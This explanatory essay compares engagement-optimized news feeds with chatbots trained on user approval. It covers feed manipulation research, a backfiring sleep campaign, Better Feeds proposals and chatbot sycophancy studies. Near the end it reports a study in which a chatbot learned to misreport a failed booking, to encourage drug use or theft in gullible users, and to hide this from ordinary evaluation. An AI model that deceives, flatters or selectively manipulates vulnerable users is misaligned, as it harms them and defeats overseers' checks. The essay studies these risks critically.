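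Deciding which changes to penalize is difficult because people's interests change anyway, and a news feed that never altered a belief would be useless. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for how people would have changed without the system. They accept that this hides a value judgement, because people might also have become more polarized without the recommender.

### How much of this happens in real feeds

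Nobody has shown that a deployed feed changes its users in order to make them more predictable, although Russell's passage reads as a description of what feeds already do. There is some evidence against the idea from YouTube, where Hosseinmardi's group found that recommendations were less partisan than what real viewers chose for themselves. A system that was pushing people towards extremes should have recommended more partisan videos than they chose. But this evidence comes from after YouTube's 2019 changes and covers only one platform.

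X's ranked feed changed some people's opinions in seven weeks. It promoted whatever was already popular, which is enough to explain the change without assuming a plan to influence them.

Carroll and colleagues regard clickbait and angry posts as the best sign that real rankers have learned to exploit people. Companies had to demote both deliberately, which suggests that the rankers had been promoting them. This is one-step exploitation, and the spread of these posts could also have come from what people chose to post and share. Better evidence will be hard to get, because outsiders cannot examine the models and a company that proved its own feed was manipulative would risk lawsuits.

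### A sleep campaign that kept people up

The formal models concern what a recommender does to its users, while a field experiment in China suggests how a recommender may respond when its owner tries to help them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time for bed. The platform wanted to reduce late-night viewing, partly to improve its image and partly because tired users may eventually leave.

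Between 1am and 5am, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most one recommendation in 400.

The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group spent 2.18 per cent more time on the app overall and 14.75 per cent more between 1am and 5am. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

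Luo and colleagues explain the result by what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would like more. When people watched the campaign's clips, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and recommended more entertainment of the same general kind. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of these users' feeds and books a 2.4 per cent smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been getting. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender does not select, stayed the same.

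Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers could not look inside the recommender, so they inferred its adaptation from the feeds. The system recommended only about one more games video a day, on top of the usual 17 or so, and one more celebrity video every five or six days. That alone seems unlikely to keep people up. Luo and colleagues think the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, since people watched a larger share of what it offered. But people who stay up later may watch more games and read fewer book reviews, in which case the late nights changed the feed, not the reverse. The theory also predicts the largest change among users who had been seeing a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

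Even so, the campaign illustrates a risk of trying to steer a system without changing its objective. The platform added a well-meant video to a system that still maximized viewing and that trained on any response to the video. Luo and colleagues add that companies could run such campaigns deliberately to find out what else people would watch. They did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so they can't say whether users were worse off.

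### Better signals and longer tests

If adding content to a feed can backfire, the alternative is to change what the feed maximizes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) makes the most detailed proposals. Its 16 contributors include Narayanan, Jonathan Stray of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and several people who have worked at the platforms. The report asks platforms to rank for "long-term value", meaning what users want when they think ahead, instead of choosing between engagement ranking and a chronological feed.

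A platform can survey a small share of users about a small share of posts, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Facebook used this method to predict whether users would rate a post as good or bad for the world. Tests have found that people are more satisfied when a ranking combines survey answers with engagement. Platforms rely more on engagement because it costs almost nothing to collect, while few people fill in surveys and those who do may not be representative. A predicted survey answer is also still a proxy, and if it carried enough weight in the ranking, people would learn to write posts that rate well.

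Quality signals assess posts without relying on users' reactions. For example, software can score a post for slurs and insults or look up a rating of the news source. This protects the measure from users' impulses, but someone has to define quality, and people with different politics will not agree on it. Bridging tries to avoid this dispute by looking for posts that both sides approve of, though the results so far are mixed.

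Users can also correct the feed with buttons such as "not interested". Few people use them, and the buttons often have little or no effect on what appears next.

*Better Feeds* also proposes a way to test whether these signals work. Each year, every platform would start a new holdout group of users, whose version of the product would stay unchanged for at least 12 months. It would then publish how many people in each group still used the platform, how satisfied they were, and how they compared on measures such as wellbeing. Platforms avoid tests this long because a change that succeeds after a year may look like a failure after a month, and because investors expect growth every quarter.

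A holdout can detect harm that ordinary tests miss. In the invented example of YouTube's 150 changes, the drop in satisfaction from any one change was too small for a test to detect, but the drops added up to 0.3 standard deviations. A company that surveyed only 200 people in the holdout and 200 outside it would probably notice a difference that large.

A holdout would not show which changes caused a difference between the groups. The survey would miss people who had quit in disgust, so the proposal also counts who stays. A company could cheat by neglecting the frozen version until it worked badly, so *Better Feeds* calls for an independent auditor. Holdouts also share a more basic limit with other experiments on individuals. Both groups read posts by the same politicians and publishers, so comparing them would miss the feed's effect on what those people and organizations post. And a holdout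 compares this year's feed with last year's, so if both rank by engagement, it can't show what a different objective would have done.

The proposal most likely to change a company's behaviour may be a less technical one from *Better Feeds*, which would require platforms to disclose the measures they use to judge their product teams. If a company pays its engineers for watch time, they will probably pursue watch time even if the company also surveys its users. Published measures and audited holdouts would also give courts numbers to check, which would help to answer the New Mexico judge's complaint that requests to redesign the ranking were too vague to enforce.

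### Two readings of the record

People who are hopeful about controlling AI can find much support in the history of the feed. Facebook's staff found within about a year that the 2018 ranking rewarded outrage. When the company stopped counting the angry reaction, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. YouTube reported halving the viewing of borderline videos that came from its recommendations. After the 2020 election, Facebook made its news feed calmer by giving more weight to one existing score. No ranker concealed what it was doing or interfered with the engineers who changed it. The obstacles were executives, competitors and the law, which people have long experience of putting pressure on.

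A pessimist can accept all of this and still object that the corrections came late. Facebook counted each angry reaction as several likes for three years before it stopped. Its chief executive kept the boost for predicted reshares on most posts after hearing that removing it reduced false content. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and Facebook replaced time spent with interactions, but the new measures still counted behaviour, and X still ranks by predicted engagement in 2026. By the time the companies made corrections, parties and publishers had changed what they posted, and users had changed whom they followed. These were also simple systems, which Russell himself wrote "aren't particularly intelligent". If companies were this slow to correct a weighted sum, they may do worse with a system that can predict the correction.

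The hopeful reading is weakest where it relies on the recommender's lack of resistance to being changed. A ranker that scores one post at a time has no representation of the engineers who might change it, so it could not have obstructed them. Its lack of resistance, like a thermostat's, is not evidence about how advanced AI would behave.

The pessimist's argument also needs narrowing, because the history of the feed is better evidence about companies than about machines. When managers agreed to change a weight, the change was usually easy and did roughly what they expected. But they judged repairs by the same measure that needed repairing, and their rivals were using it too. Both problems could recur with an AI system that has no goals of its own and does exactly what its owner asks.

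### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots are a partial test of whether the pattern repeats. Companies train them in part on people's ratings of their answers, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by being right or by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In a post-mortem in May, OpenAI said that one likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but small-scale A/B tests had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. Like Facebook in 2018, it adopted a plausible proxy, tested it briefly and launched despite a warning. OpenAI fixed the problem far more quickly than Facebook did, because the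 fault was obvious to users and the company could restore the previous version.

Restoring it did not end sycophancy. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four Stanford colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the models' answers with people's answers. People sided with the writer 39 per cent of the time. Lee puts the models' average 49 percentage points higher, at about 88 per cent, but English-language reports wrote "49% more often", which would mean about 58 per cent. Lee's reading fits better with the 94 per cent figure for the most agreeable model. In about 2,000 cases where most Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

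In the Stanford team's experiments with 2,405 people, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologize after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Participants also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that selected models by repeat use would select for sycophancy. The always-supportive chatbot, which TechNews' *AI 比朋友更懂你？* (2026) calls a carefully designed psychological trap, can arise without anyone designing it if each round of training keeps what users prefer.

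Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, uses a newer experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart to argue that agreeable AI is the accumulated result of people's own choices. This is close to what Winner meant by drift. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its usual settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The popular model had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

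Training a chatbot on user approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage drug use or theft in users who gave good ratings for encouragement. In one test, only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. An average across all users would hardly have shown the problem, and averages can hide harm to teenagers in the same way.

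These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn manipulation. It was enough that manipulation could earn a good rating. The experiment made this fairly easy, since the susceptible users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible and another language model supplied the ratings. The limits of the attempted fixes are more worrying. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the chatbot did better on standard safety tests but manipulated users almost as much as before. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

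### Where the comparison fails

Chatbots should be easier to correct than feeds in several respects. A chatbot writes its own answers, while a feed chooses among posts that other people have written. OpenAI could undo the update behind GPT-4o's flattery in a way that Facebook could not undo its 2018 ranking change, because no publisher or political party had reorganized around that flattery. OpenAI also releases its models in separate versions and can go back to an earlier one, whereas a feed learns every day from a public that is adapting to it.

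People can also give a chatbot instructions in words. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported by Lee, telling chatbots not to simply agree cut the number of replies that endorsed a user's delusions by 73.8 per cent. A ranking formula can't take such instructions, so an engineer who wants it to be less flattering has to find a number that represents flattery.

The same ability makes chatbots more dangerous than feeds in another way. A ranker can only promote a misleading post that somebody has already written, whereas a chatbot can compose a lie for one person in a private conversation, where no other reader will object. The long-run incentive that a one-step ranker lacks may also matter more for chatbots, because a company can train them on the outcome of a whole conversation.

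Chatbots also show a weakness in the main remedy for feeds. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms rely less on clicks and more on what users say they value. But a thumbs-up is already a user's stated opinion, and training chatbots on it helped produce the flattery. Asking users is therefore not enough by itself, and the result depends heavily on what they are asked. In Hall and Hart's experiment, a company that asked which chatbot people would use again would have picked the one that agreed with them, but if it had asked how much they had learned, it would have picked the one that argued.
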